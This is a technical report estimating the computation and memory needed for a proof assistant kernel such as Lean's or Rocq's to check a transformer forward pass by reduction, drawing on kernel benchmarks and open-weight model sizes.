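# The cost of checking a large transformer's forward pass inside a proof assistant kernel

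## What would a kernel have to do to check one forward pass?

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking it. Mathematicians use proof assistants to check long proofs, and engineers use them to prove that software meets its specification. Lean, Coq (now called Rocq) and Isabelle are among the best known. In each of them, one small component, the kernel, accepts or rejects every proof. The rest of the system, including the automation that searches for proofs and any AI model that writes them, can contain mistakes without letting a false theorem through.

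A neural network's output is a fixed function of its weights and its input, so "this network, given this input, produces this output" is a mathematical statement, and a kernel can prove it, if it is true, by doing the arithmetic. The same holds in principle for a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. A forward pass is one run of the transformer from input tokens (words or pieces of words) to output scores. So far people have carried out such proofs only for very small networks, mostly because of the computing resources that larger ones would require.

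Any estimate of the resources needed for this check combines figures that are not equally reliable, so each figure below has a label. A *measured* figure is a published timing or count, a *derived* figure is calculated from other figures, and an *assumed* figure is an illustrative value.

### Terms and reduction

According to Lean's reference manual, the core theory is simple enough for others to implement independently, which lowers the risk that a bug lets a false theorem through. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing such an implementation, says the job takes more than an afternoon but is feasible for a determined amateur. The three main procedures are inference, reduction and a test for definitional equality.

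All three work on terms, which are tree-shaped expressions. The kernel stores every statement, proof and number as a term. The term for 2 + 3 has addition at the root and the two numbers below it. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. To check a proof, the kernel infers the type of the proof term and checks that it matches the theorem's statement.

That comparison requires computation. Two terms are definitionally equal if, roughly, they can be rewritten to the same form. This rewriting is called reduction, and it has a few rules with Greek names. Delta replaces a name with its definition, and beta substitutes an argument into the body of a function. Iota picks the right branch of a case distinction once the shape of the value is known, and zeta expands a local abbreviation. *Notes on Lean* has a short example of each, all proved by `rfl`.

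`rfl`, short for reflexivity, is a proof that a thing equals itself. The kernel accepts `rfl` as a proof that f(x) = y only if f(x) and y are the same by definition, so it has to reduce f(x) and check whether the result is y. The user supplies no further argument, as the chapter *Definitional equality* in the same guide explains. Computing a result this way is called in-kernel evaluation. The alternative, compiled evaluation, runs the same definition as machine code outside the kernel. It is much faster, but it adds the compiler to the trusted computing base, the set of software and hardware that must be correct for the claim to hold.

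The proof of a forward pass is about one line long, so all the work is in checking it. Checking can take a second or a century, depending on how much computation the left side of the equation requires.

### One neuron by hand

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, present a framework for defining, running and verifying neural networks in Lean, and their first code example is a model with two inputs and one neuron. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies ReLU, the function that leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. With integer weights 3 and −2, bias 1 and inputs 4 and 5 (all assumed), a Lean version could read:

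```
def relu : Int → Int
  | .ofNat n   => .ofNat n
  | .negSucc _ => 0

def neuron (w₁ w₂ b x₁ x₂ : Int) : Int :=
  relu (w₁ * x₁ + w₂ * x₂ + b)

theorem pass : neuron 3 (-2) 1 4 5 = 3 := rfl
```

Lean builds its integers from two cases, `ofNat` for zero and above and `negSucc` for below zero, so ReLU is a single case distinction. The kernel meets the left-hand side of the theorem and rewrites it:

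1. Delta replaces `neuron` by its definition, and beta puts the five numbers in their places. The term is now relu(3·4 + (−2)·5 + 1).
2. Delta opens up `relu`. Its case distinction is stuck until the kernel knows whether the argument is negative, so the argument comes next.
3. The products reduce to 12 and −10, and the sum to 2 and then, with the bias, to 3.
4. The number 3 falls under `ofNat`, so iota selects the first branch and returns 3.
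5. The right-hand side is also 3. The two sides match and the kernel accepts `rfl`.

If the theorem had claimed 4, the kernel would still have computed 3, failed to match it with 4, and rejected the proof. With inputs 1 and 4, the sum is 3 − 8 + 1 = −4, so the second branch applies and the provable output is 0.

In step 3, the kernel has to unfold several layers of notation behind `*` before it reaches multiplication itself. In the textbook definition, a natural number is zero with some number of successors applied to it, addition moves successors across one at a time, and multiplication is repeated addition. By those rules, 3 × 4 takes 21 applications of iota and 100 × 100 takes 10,201 (derived). Checking a forward pass of any significant size this way would be impractical. Lean's kernel instead has built-in arithmetic for natural numbers, which computes the whole product in one step. How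 many such steps a kernel can do per second has to be measured.

The neuron needed two multiply-adds, each consisting of one multiplication and one addition. A layer of a real network has many such neurons, and a network has many layers, with some other operations between them. As the network grows, the kernel performs the same kinds of steps, but on a larger term and with more reductions.

### Three claims that sound alike

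"The network gives y on x" can be an exact claim, that N(W, x) = y for a network N with weights W, or a tolerance claim, that every output lies within some ε of the stated value. People who ask for a "verified network" usually want a set claim, meaning a claim that for every input x in a set S, the output has some property, such as naming the right digit or not recommending a certain action.

An exact claim implies the tolerance claim for the same y, but neither does much to establish a set claim. For example, George and colleagues' linear classifier for handwritten digits labels 349 of 360 test images correctly (measured), and each correct label is a fact about one input. For 318 of those 349 images, a checker written in Lean also confirmed that the label stays the same for every input whose features each differ from the image's by at most 0.02 (measured). The other 31 images are labelled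 correctly but have no certificate for the inputs around them.

One could prove a claim about a finite set of inputs by running the forward pass on each one. If each of the classifier's 64 features could take just two values (assumed), that would mean 2⁶⁴ passes, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ (derived). Proofs over many inputs therefore need a method other than running them all.

From here on, "one checked forward pass" means a proof by reduction of the exact claim on one input, and it is the unit for measuring the kernel's work. Such a proof establishes little compared with a proof of a claim about a set of inputs, but it requires only arithmetic, with no analysis of the network, and anyone can count the operations before running them.

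### Counting the work

Most of a transformer's arithmetic is multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. Multiplying a vector by an m × k matrix takes m·k multiply-adds, one per weight, so processing a token that passes through N weights takes about N multiply-adds. This count is slightly too high because a bias requires only an addition and looking up a token's embedding requires no arithmetic.

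In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds many alternative blocks ("experts"), and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Each token therefore uses only some of the weights, called the active parameters, and N counts only these.

Attention adds a cost that does not depend on the number of weights. In each layer the current token compares itself with every earlier token by multiplying two vectors of width d, and then forms a weighted average of vectors of the same width. Over n earlier tokens this comes to n·d multiply-adds for the comparisons and n·d for the average. With L layers:

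work for one token ≈ N + 2·L·n·d

For a text of T tokens, n runs from 0 up to T − 1, and these values add up to about T²/2. So

work for T tokens ≈ T·N + L·d·T²

A forward pass over 1,000 tokens takes roughly 1.03 × 10¹² multiply-adds (derived) in a model with a billion parameters, 16 layers and width 2,048 (all assumed, including the text length). The weights account for 1,000 × 10⁹ = 10¹² of these, and attention adds 16 × 2,048 × 1,000² ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁰, or about 3%. The model's shape is realistic. By the usual rule of thumb of 12·d² weights per layer, where d is the width, the layers hold 805 million parameters, and a vocabulary of 95,000 tokens brings the total to almost exactly a billion.

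The 3% figure holds only for short texts. The work on attention grows with the square of T, and in this model it equals the work on the weights at T = N/(L·d), or about 30,500 tokens (derived).

The formula counts only multiply-adds, so it leaves out other operations, such as the exponentials in softmax. Softmax turns attention comparisons into weights for the average, and it needs one exponential for each pair of tokens in each attention head (each layer splits its width among several heads). With 32 heads per layer, the 1,000-token pass needs about 2.6 × 10⁸ exponentials. If each takes as much work as 100 multiply-adds, they add 2.5% to the formula's count (derived, with both the 32 and the 100 assumed), which is small enough to ignore in an order-of-magnitude estimate.

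The formula overstates the work if the check needs only the scores after the last token. The kernel can then skip the final output matrix at the other 999 positions, which cuts the total by almost a fifth in this example. Checking a 1,000-token reply that a model has already written requires the scores at every position, but a single pass over the finished text produces them all.

### A ladder of sizes

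To put 10¹² multiply-adds in perspective, this report uses three networks for comparison throughout. The smallest is the digit classifier of George and colleagues, which maps 64 features to 10 scores and has 650 parameters (64 × 10 weights and 10 biases). The second has a shape common in teaching and benchmarks. It takes the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image through two layers of 512 neurons to 10 scores, and has 669,706 parameters. The largest is the billion-parameter transformer.

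The largest models whose weights anyone can download are Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). K3.1 Pro has the same total (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*), and the company describes it as a further-trained version of K3 (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). An article in the Chinese technology press also puts its active parameters at about 104 billion (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

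DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, lists 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters on the model card for the DeepSeek-V4-Pro preview. SemiAnalysis notes that the card for the final release in August lists 1.7 trillion. Mistral Large 4 has one trillion total parameters and also 49 billion active ones, according to Franzen (2026), *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

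| Model | Parameters, total | Multiply-adds per input or token, without attention | Standing of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-to-10 digit classifier | 650 | 640 | derived from the layer sizes |
| 784-512-512-10 network | 669,706 | 668,672 | derived from the layer sizes |
| Transformer, 16 layers of width 2,048 | 1 billion | about 1 billion | total assumed, work derived |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | about 49 billion | total measured (developer's count), work derived |
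| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preview | 1.6 trillion | about 49 billion | total measured (developer's count), work derived |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion | total measured (developer's count), work derived |

The work for a single input or token is about 160 million times as great in the last row of the table as in the first (derived). A 1,000-token pass through Kimi K3 takes about 1.04 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds on the weights alone.

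The attention formula fits K3 badly because only 24 of its 93 layers compare each token with all earlier ones. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which SemiAnalysis classes as linear attention, meaning that the work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. This hardly matters at 1,000 tokens. Attention would add 0.6% even if all 93 layers used full attention at the card's width of 7,168, and it adds under 0.2% with 24 layers (derived). 问舟 reports that Moonshot replaced some of the full-attention layers in K3.1 Pro with sparse ones, which skip most of the comparisons. T·N is therefore a good estimate for the open models of late 2026 on any text short enough that someone might consider checking it.

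Total parameters still matter, though more for storage than for work. K3's router picks 16 of the 896 experts in a layer for each token, so a kernel checking one token could leave out most of them. To check a longer text, it would need practically all 2.8 trillion weights as terms. If the router chose experts evenly and independently (assumed, though real routers are less regular), the chance that a given expert stayed idle through 1,000 tokens would be about 1 in 67 million (derived).

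The ladder includes only open-weight models because the developers of the leading closed models do not publish their sizes. Those models may be larger or smaller than K3, and any cost estimate for them would be a guess.

### Integers and floating point

The neuron above had integer weights, so the order in which its products were added didn't matter. Networks normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of a sum can affect its result. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. One output of a transformer layer is a sum of thousands of products. Graphics processors split such sums among many parallel units, and George and colleagues note that the order of some of these sums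 may vary between runs. Until the order is fixed, "the network gives y on x" is not a definite statement, so it can't be proved.

Lean's kernel can't evaluate a forward pass that uses Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, because it has no definition of them to unfold. George and colleagues get round this by defining 32-bit floating point bit by bit inside Lean, including the rounding rules and special values such as infinities. This makes the semantics precise but the computation much slower. One stage of a controller-training task took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library, and about 1,212 seconds with the bit-level numbers (measured), or about 80,000 times as long (derived). Both runs executed as ordinary programs outside the kernel, so reduction inside the kernel would add to that time.

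Real numbers avoid rounding. *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq* (Aleksandrov and Völlinger, 2023) uses them instead of floats to support reasoning about derivatives. Its example is a small layer with weights 2.7, 0, 1 and 0.01 and biases 1 and 0.25. Reals suit general theorems about a network, but Coq's standard reals do not reduce to numerals, so a kernel cannot compute the layer's output by evaluation alone.

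Multiplying by 100, however, turns those weights into 270, 0, 100 and 1 and the biases into 100 and 25. On the input (1, −200), the original layer with ReLU gives 3.7 and 0, and the scaled one gives the same answer in hundredths, 370 and 0. Quantisation is a rougher version of this. Developers round trained weights to a few bits each and keep a scale factor alongside, mainly to save memory. Once the weights and inputs are integers, a kernel can evaluate a layer exactly. The order of summation no longer matters, and there is no overflow because the kernel's integers have no fixed size. The numbers also stay manageable within a layer, since a sum of 2,048 products of 8-bit integers never exceeds 2²⁵ in size (derived). Between layers, the definition has to scale results back down to 8 bits, or they would grow with every matrix. This involves rounding, but the definition states how and where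 to round, so the result is still unique.

A kernel could already hold the weights of some large open models exactly, as integers plus scales. Moonshot AI trained K3 to work with weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each weight is a small integer times a power of two shared by a block of 32 weights. But the activations, the values that pass between layers, are in an 8-bit floating-point format, and graphics processors typically add up the products in floating point. Softmax is another obstacle, because exponentials are generally irrational and an exact claim has to replace them with an integer approximation, such as a table.

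The kernel can therefore efficiently evaluate only an integer version of the model, which may differ slightly from the one that a company serves. If two experts in a mixture-of-experts model have nearly the same router score, a change in the last digit can send a token to a different expert, and later values may diverge. George and colleagues face the same gap between their framework's definitions and fast code on graphics processors, and they list agreement between the two as an assumption where they have only tested it. A theorem about an integer transformer would need to state a similar assumption.

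## How fast do kernels compute?

The time a check takes is the number of multiply-adds divided by the kernel rate, r, which is the number of multiply-adds a kernel completes per second by reduction. Few benchmarks measure r. Most benchmarks time ordinary proofs, which contain little arithmetic. Some timings of neural networks in proof assistants come from compiled evaluation, in which the kernel does none of the arithmetic. Estimates of r therefore rely on indirect measurements and are given as a range.

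### Isabelle and Candle

*Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026) presents a tool that imports trained networks from the machine-learning library TensorFlow.js into Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used form of Isabelle. The tool imports feed-forward networks, in which values flow only from input to output. Two small examples, Compass and a line classifier, demonstrate how to prove properties of a network but don't test speed.

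Brucker and Stell's work is useful here mainly for its choice of data structures. They define networks as graphs of neurons, as layers built from lists, and as layers built from vectors and matrices. They describe the list version as "optimised for execution" and recommend it for verifying a particular network. The matrix version is better for general theorems, and they prove that the two layer versions agree. Lean users face the same choice, and the wrong data structure can make their computations a thousand times slower.

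A running time from Isabelle is hard to interpret unless the evaluation method is named. Isabelle's kernel has no built-in evaluator for functions like these, only a small set of inference rules that each produce a new theorem, so evaluating a network inside the kernel takes a great many inferences. The method `code_simp` works this way. The method `eval` instead generates a Standard ML program, compiles it and runs it, so it requires trusting both the code generator and the compiler.

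A kernel in the HOL family (proof assistants for higher-order logic, such as Isabelle) can have a fast evaluator too. Abrahamsson and Myreen added one to Candle, another member of the family, in 2023. Their compute primitive is a single kernel rule that runs a program over natural numbers and pairs in an interpreter and returns the result as a theorem. They measured speed-ups of several orders of magnitude on certain proofs by evaluation. They also proved the new rule sound, so users do not have to take the extra code on trust. The speed-up is relative to long chains of inferences, so it does not translate into multiply-adds per second.

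### Fast numbers and slow arrays in Lean

In the Lean community chat thread *Way to turn off integer optimisations?*, Mr Proof (2025) asked which parts of Lean use fast unverified code in place of slow definitions. Robin Arnez, another participant, listed 15 functions on natural numbers for which the kernel does this, including addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, remainders, powers, comparisons and bit shifts. When one of these functions is applied to numerals, the kernel usually passes the numbers to GMP, a C library for large integers, and puts the result back into the term.

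GMP is therefore part of the trusted computing base. Henrik Böving points out in the same discussion that a bug in it might let someone prove a false statement in the official kernel. A second kernel with a different integer library could catch the error. Nanoda, a Lean kernel written in Rust, uses a library that shares no code directly with GMP.

The kernel has no such shortcut for other types. To multiply two signed integers, such as those in the neuron of the previous section, it first checks their signs and then multiplies natural numbers.

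Arrays are a bigger problem. A compiled Lean program can look up any array element in constant time. Arnez explains that lookup time in the kernel grows in proportion to the array's length, because the kernel represents the array as a wrapped list and has to step through it.

Suppose a neuron has 2,048 inputs (assumed) and its definition looks up each weight by its position in a list. The kernel then takes 0 + 1 + … + 2,047 steps, or about 2.1 million (derived), to reach the weights. A definition that traverses the list once, multiplying as it goes, takes 2,048 steps. Both definitions compute the same function, and both would be quick in a compiled program with arrays. A value of r is therefore valid only for an efficient definition, and the rest of this estimate assumes one that works through lists in order.

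Lean users can also easily time the wrong thing. The commands `decide` and `native_decide` both prove a statement by evaluating it, but `native_decide`, which Arnez describes as fast but "quite simple to break", uses compiled evaluation instead of the kernel's. `decide` does use the kernel, but it first evaluates the statement in the elaborator (the component that turns a user's text into terms). An example from Bhavik Mehta in the same thread uses `decide +kernel`, which skips the elaborator's evaluation.

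### Timing a matrix product

The Lean Kernel Arena avoids this problem by timing the kernel alone. It runs 36 checkers, including the official Lean kernel, on the same files. These files contain proofs already exported from Lean as text (Breitner, 2026), so the timings exclude the elaborator.

The times below come from the site as of 28 November 2026. They are virtual times, which the Arena calculates by counting a checker's instructions and assuming 6 billion instructions per second. This makes results comparable across computers but leaves out the time a processor spends waiting for memory, so a computation that fills several gigabytes may take longer on a real machine.

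One of the tests, gf3-matrix-product, is close to what a network layer needs. GF(3) is arithmetic with the numbers 0, 1 and 2, wrapping around at 3, so 2 × 2 = 1. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*, version 4.35.0 of the official kernel takes 1.82 seconds and 3.5 GB of memory on this test (measured). The smallest tests take about 32 milliseconds, which is essentially start-up time. That leaves 1.79 seconds for the matrix product (derived). Little of this is spent reading the file, since another test with a file three quarters as large finishes in 88 milliseconds in total.

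If the matrices were n by n, the product would take n³ multiply-adds, and r would be n³/1.79. The Arena's results tables do not list n, but r would be about 15,000 per second at n = 30 and about 560,000 per second at n = 100 (derived).

The matrix file's size, 781.8 KB, suggests an upper limit on r. In this format, every node of every term has its own line. The file for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, has 112.1 million lines in 5.9 GB, or 53 bytes per line, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*. A much smaller test averages 42. The matrix file should therefore have between 15,000 and 18,500 lines (derived). If it writes out both matrices and their product entry by entry, with at least one line per entry (assumed), three 78 by 78 matrices would fill almost all of the 18,500 lines. Multiplying two matrices of that size takes 474,552 multiply-adds, so r would be at most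 about 265,000 per second (derived). The limit would not hold if the test generated its matrices from a formula or stored many entries in one number.

A different test, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/church-numerals"*, allows an estimate of kernel speed from the number of reduction steps. It uses Church numerals, which represent a number k as a function that applies another function k times. The kernel multiplies 120 by 121, multiplies 121 by 120, and confirms that the results match. Each product takes 14,520 beta steps, which substitute arguments into functions, and the test involves little other work.

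The official kernel takes 51.3 milliseconds to run this test (measured), or 19.5 milliseconds excluding start-up. That comes to 1.5 million beta steps per second if the kernel computes both products in full, and 0.7 million if it computes only one (derived). At 6 billion instructions per second, each step takes between 4,000 and 8,000 instructions. In each step, the kernel has to find where the argument goes, build a new term and check whether it has already encountered that term.

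A multiply-add takes many such steps. The kernel has to split the first weight off one list and the first input off another, then unfold the notation behind `*` and `+`, before it can call GMP twice. At 10 to 100 steps per multiply-add (assumed), r would be between 7,000 and 150,000 per second (derived). This estimate treats the other kinds of reduction as taking equally long, which is probably wrong in detail, but the result is consistent with the limit from the matrix test.

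The matrix test may be easier than a real layer of the same size, because GF(3) has only nine possible products and kernels cache results. With 8-bit weights and 8-bit inputs, there are 65,536 possible products, so a cache would help less often. The size of the numbers should matter less than caching, because most instructions handle terms and few do arithmetic.

### What faster kernels gain

A rewritten Lean kernel called nano-lean checks Mathlib in 63 seconds (measured), 32 times as fast as the official kernel, which takes 33.7 minutes. Nano-lean also gives the right answer on all 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena that have an expected outcome. Its advantage is much smaller for arithmetic. It takes about 0.83 seconds to compute the matrix product, only 2.2 times as fast as the official kernel. A 32-fold speedup would have reduced that time to 57 milliseconds (derived).

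Other kernels do worse. Gruszka, which is 26 times as fast as the official kernel on Mathlib, is 33% slower on the matrix product.

| Kernel | Speed on Mathlib, relative to official | Speed on the matrix product, relative to official |
|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | 32 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |
| gruszka | 26 times as fast | takes 33% longer |
| kefir | 5.9 times as fast | 2.4 times as fast |
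| nanoda | 2.1 times as fast | takes 59% longer |
| official, nightly build | takes 19% less time | takes 29% longer |
| tenet-hs | takes 59% longer | takes 24% less time |

All of these ratios are measured. On Mathlib, 19 checkers are faster than the official kernel. On the matrix product, 4 are faster, and Kefir is the fastest. The nightly build, a newer version of the official kernel, also got faster on ordinary proofs and slower on the matrix product.

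The rewritten kernels probably get most of their speed by skipping work. On a test called proj-applied-struct, the official kernel takes 14 seconds and nano-lean is 11,318 times as fast. No program could carry out the same steps that much faster, so nano-lean must be avoiding nearly all of them. A kernel can do this by storing the results of earlier comparisons, by not evaluating an argument until it is needed, or by checking whether two terms match before unfolding them. In the discussion that Breitner opened, Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, gives more ordinary reasons for its lead on Mathlib: simpler data structures and memory management, and perhaps a way of naming variables that makes caching work better.

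A kernel can often skip work when checking ordinary proofs, because it rarely has to unfold the large definitions they mention and the same subterms recur. An exact matrix product allows few shortcuts, since every entry depends on a full row and a full column. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/grind-ring-5"*, an algebra test, falls between these two cases. Its large proof term needs fast reduction, and nano-lean is 10 times as fast as the official kernel on it.

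Speed at elementary steps also doesn't reliably predict speed on larger computations. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* lists 4.45 milliseconds for the Church numerals, including about half a millisecond of start-up. Excluding start-up time, kiota is 5 times as fast as the official kernel on that test (derived), but on the matrix product it takes 2.89 seconds, 59% longer than the official kernel. The estimate of r from beta steps could therefore be quite inaccurate, even for the official kernel.

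A benchmark result on Mathlib is a very poor guide to how fast a kernel would check a transformer. Treating nano-lean's 32-fold gain as a general speed-up would underestimate the time for the matrix product by a factor of about 15, and doing the same with gruszka's 26-fold gain would underestimate it by a factor of about 35 (derived). The best measured improvement on the matrix product is 2.4-fold, which is small compared with the uncertainty in r.

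A function's definition can affect speed more than the choice of kernel. On the ite-taken-branch test, the official kernel takes 19.4 seconds and nano-lean takes about 0.04. Judging by its name, the test is about evaluating only the branch of an if-then-else that applies. ReLU is naturally an if-then-else, so a careless definition of it could hit the same problem thousands of times per layer. The definition in the previous section uses a plain case distinction on the sign instead.

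### Rocq's three evaluators

Rocq has more options for computation than Lean. Its default method, lazy reduction, rewrites terms much as Lean's kernel does. It evaluates an argument only when its value is needed, then saves the result for reuse.

Rocq's `vm_compute` command translates a term into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, and runs it on a virtual machine that is part of the kernel. This avoids most of the work of building and searching terms at every step. It counts as in-kernel evaluation because users already trust the virtual machine's code.

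Rocq's `native_compute` command translates a term into an OCaml program, compiles it to machine code, runs it and translates the result back into a term. Boespflug, Dénès and Grégoire described the method in 2011. The kernel starts this process itself, but the result depends on the OCaml compiler, so this is effectively compiled evaluation. According to Rocq's reference manual, it is typically two to five times faster than bytecode evaluation. Compilation also takes time, so the method is worthwhile only for long computations.

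Rocq's kernel also has built-in 63-bit integers, 64-bit floating-point numbers and arrays with constant-time access. With these, a matrix product would probably run much faster in Rocq than in Lean. They also enlarge the trusted computing base, because the code for each built-in operation must be trusted to match the operation's definition in the logic.

The proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value shows how large a computation Rocq can handle. The value, 47,176,870, is the greatest number of steps that a Turing machine with five states and two symbols can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. To prove this, an online collaboration called bbchallenge used Rocq to decide whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts (measured). Some machines take far more work to decide than others, and none of that work is matrix arithmetic, so the count cannot be converted into a value of r. The proof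 does show that users of a proof assistant will accept a theorem that rests on a very long computation.

### Compiled Lean can be slow too

Compiled evaluation should be much faster than reduction, but only if the data structures allow it. Cathcart Burn (2025) used `native_decide` to prove that the area of a shape equals a fraction with more than 100 digits in both the numerator and denominator. Earlier stack overflows had suggested that the kernel could not handle the computation. A test with a vector and a matrix of width 500 took 5 seconds in one version of Lean and 30 seconds in another (measured). The time seemed to grow with the square of the width in the faster version and with its cube in the slower one.

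Assuming the test is a single product, it needs 250,000 multiply-adds, which works out to at most 50,000 per second. That is no faster than some estimates for the kernel. One probable cause is that Mathlib defines a matrix as a function from positions to values. Such a function does not store its results, so Lean may recompute an entry each time the program reads it.

In a network with several layers, the amount of recomputation multiplies with each layer. The 784-512-512-10 network from the previous section needs 668,672 multiply-adds if each layer stores its output. Without storage, computing each of the 10 outputs requires recomputing all 512 values of the second layer, and each of those requires recomputing all 512 values of the first. This takes about 2.06 billion multiply-adds, or 3,100 times as many (derived).

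George and colleagues also define tensors, the arrays of numbers that pass between layers, as functions, which makes proofs easier. They add an operation called materialisation, which replaces the function with a stored array of the same values.

The framework separates claims the kernel has checked from the results of running code. The kernel checks theorems about the computation graph, a list of a network's operations in order. The bit-level version of 32-bit floating point runs as compiled Lean, so its results also depend on the compiler. The framework can also call fast GPU code, which Lean has not verified.

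The compiled bit-level version was about 80,000 times as slow as PyTorch, and reduction would be slower still. The kernel would have to split every number into sign, exponent and digits, do the arithmetic, and round. If this takes 50 natural-number operations and an integer multiply-add takes 2 (both assumed), the floating-point rate would be about r/25 (derived).

### The range for r

The two estimates for the official Lean kernel range from 7,000 to 265,000 multiply-adds per second. The central value used here is 10⁵, the nearest power of ten to the range's geometric mean of about 43,000. The low value is 10⁴. The high value is 10⁶, rounded up from about 640,000, which is the limit of 265,000 multiplied by kefir's gain of 2.4.

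All three values assume an integer network, a definition that goes through lists in order, a single processor core, and enough memory. At the central value, the kernel uses 60,000 instructions for each multiply-add (derived). A processor can do the same multiply-add with one instruction, and usually does several at once.

| System and task | Where the computation runs | What the figure measures | Figure | Standing |
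|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle/HOL, small networks | depends on the method | proofs of properties | no rate | – |
| Candle, compute primitive | in the kernel | gain over chains of inferences | several orders of magnitude | measured |
| Lean, official kernel, Church numerals | in the kernel | beta steps per second | 0.7 to 1.5 million | derived |
| Lean, official kernel, GF(3) matrix product | in the kernel | time for one product | 1.82 s | measured |
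| Lean, nano-lean, same product | in the kernel | time for one product | 0.83 s | derived from the measured ratio |
| Rocq, native compilation | compiled | gain over bytecode | typically 2 to 5 times | manual's estimate |
| Rocq, fifth Busy Beaver value | Rocq evaluation | Turing machines decided | 181,385,789 | measured |
| Lean, vector and matrix of width 500 | compiled | time for one test | 5 s or 30 s | measured |
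| Lean, bit-level 32-bit floats | compiled | time for one training stage | 1,212 s (PyTorch: 0.015 s) | measured |
| **Kernel rate r, low** | in the kernel | multiply-adds per second | 10⁴ | derived, with assumptions |
| **Kernel rate r, central** | in the kernel | multiply-adds per second | 10⁵ | derived, with assumptions |
| **Kernel rate r, high** | in the kernel | multiply-adds per second | 10⁶ | derived, with assumptions |

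## How much memory does a weight take inside a kernel?

All three values of r depend on the computer having enough memory. A check needs storage for the weights, which have to be available as terms, and working memory for the new terms that the computation produces. The shape of a term gives a fair estimate of storage. Working memory has to be measured, and it is by far the larger requirement for a large network in a single proof.

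### One list entry as a term

Lean builds a list with `cons`, which puts one element in front of an existing list. The list [3, 1, 2] is `cons 3 (cons 1 (cons 2 nil))`, with the type of the elements as a further argument that Lean normally hides. In a Lean term, each application node joins one function to one argument, so an entry with the weight 3 takes three nodes:

```
A = cons applied to Int
B = A applied to 3
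C = B applied to the rest of the list
```

Node A is the same for every entry, so the kernel needs only one copy. That leaves B and C. The "rest of the list" in C is a pointer to the C node of the next entry.

An application node takes 32 bytes in the official kernel (assumed): 8 each for a header with a reference count, a pointer to the function, a pointer to the argument, and a cached summary of the term. Each weight takes two nodes, or 64 bytes (derived), if entries with the same value share one literal. A separate literal for each entry would add about 40 bytes per weight (assumed). On a graphics processor, an 8-bit weight takes 1 byte.

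B can also be shared, because it is the same term wherever a 3 occurs. An 8-bit weight has at most 256 possible values, so 256 copies of B are enough for a whole model. Each weight then takes only its C node, or 32 bytes (derived). A negative value needs an extra node for `negSucc`, but only once per value, so signs add no memory per weight.

How much of a list the kernel shares in memory depends on where the list came from. According to the test descriptions in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "always-decline"*, the export format records a repeated expression once, and later lines refer to it by number. A kernel that builds one node per line therefore stores each repeated expression only once. But a list that the kernel produces itself during reduction may contain duplicates. For a weight in a list, 64 bytes is the cautious estimate and 32 bytes is the best case.

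Mathlib is a rough check on the node size. The official kernel's memory use peaks at 9.9 GB on a file of 112.1 million lines (measured), or 88 bytes per line (derived). This includes caches and names as well as nodes, so 32 bytes per node is plausible. Lean Kernel Arena lists peaks of 5.0 GB for nano-lean and 2.5 GB for kefir, or 45 and 22 bytes per line (derived). Kefir must therefore use smaller nodes or discard some of them during the check. Nodes are smaller if they refer to each other by 32-bit numbers instead of 64-bit addresses, but 32 bits can number only 4.3 billion nodes, too few for a list of a trillion weights.

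A single list of a billion weights would also be a term a billion levels deep, and a program that descends it recursively would run out of stack space. A test posted in the Lean community chat sets Lean's recursion limit to 2,000 for a list of only 256 numbers. One list per matrix row, with a few thousand entries each, is safer. The outer list of rows adds well under 1% to the total memory.

### Rocq's lists and arrays

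Rocq stores an application with all its arguments together. A list entry is a small block that points to `cons` and to an array of three arguments: the type, the weight and the rest of the list. Assuming this layout, with an 8-byte header on each, the block takes 24 bytes and the array 32, for a total of 56 bytes per weight. Equal weights can be shared, but there is no separate node B to share, so this figure doesn't fall to 32.

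Rocq's built-in arrays are much denser. An array needs one 8-byte word per entry (assumed).

Lean's kernel has no comparable array. Its only compact built-in data are large natural numbers and string literals. A string takes about a byte per character, but the kernel has to expand it into a list before computing with individual characters, which brings back the list's memory overhead. Breitner suggested in 2024 that a table could be stored in one large number, because lists are wasteful. This technique is called packing, and a section below covers it.

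### What sharing can save

Sharing greatly reduces the memory needed for very regular data. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/shared-subterm"* builds a binary tree of depth 1,000 by using each tree as both halves of the next. The tree would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ leaves if written out in full. The official kernel finishes the test in 62 milliseconds with 99 MB of memory, close to the 92 MB it uses for the smallest tests (measured).

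Trained weights are not regular in this way. Two lists can share a tail only if they agree from some position to the end. A billion 4-bit weights in rows of 2,048 make about 488,000 rows. If all 16 values are equally likely and independent (assumed), most rows share their last four entries with another row, because there are only 65,536 possible endings of that length. Few rows share much more than five entries, because there are already over a million possible endings of length five. Sharing tails therefore saves about 0.2% of the nodes (derived).

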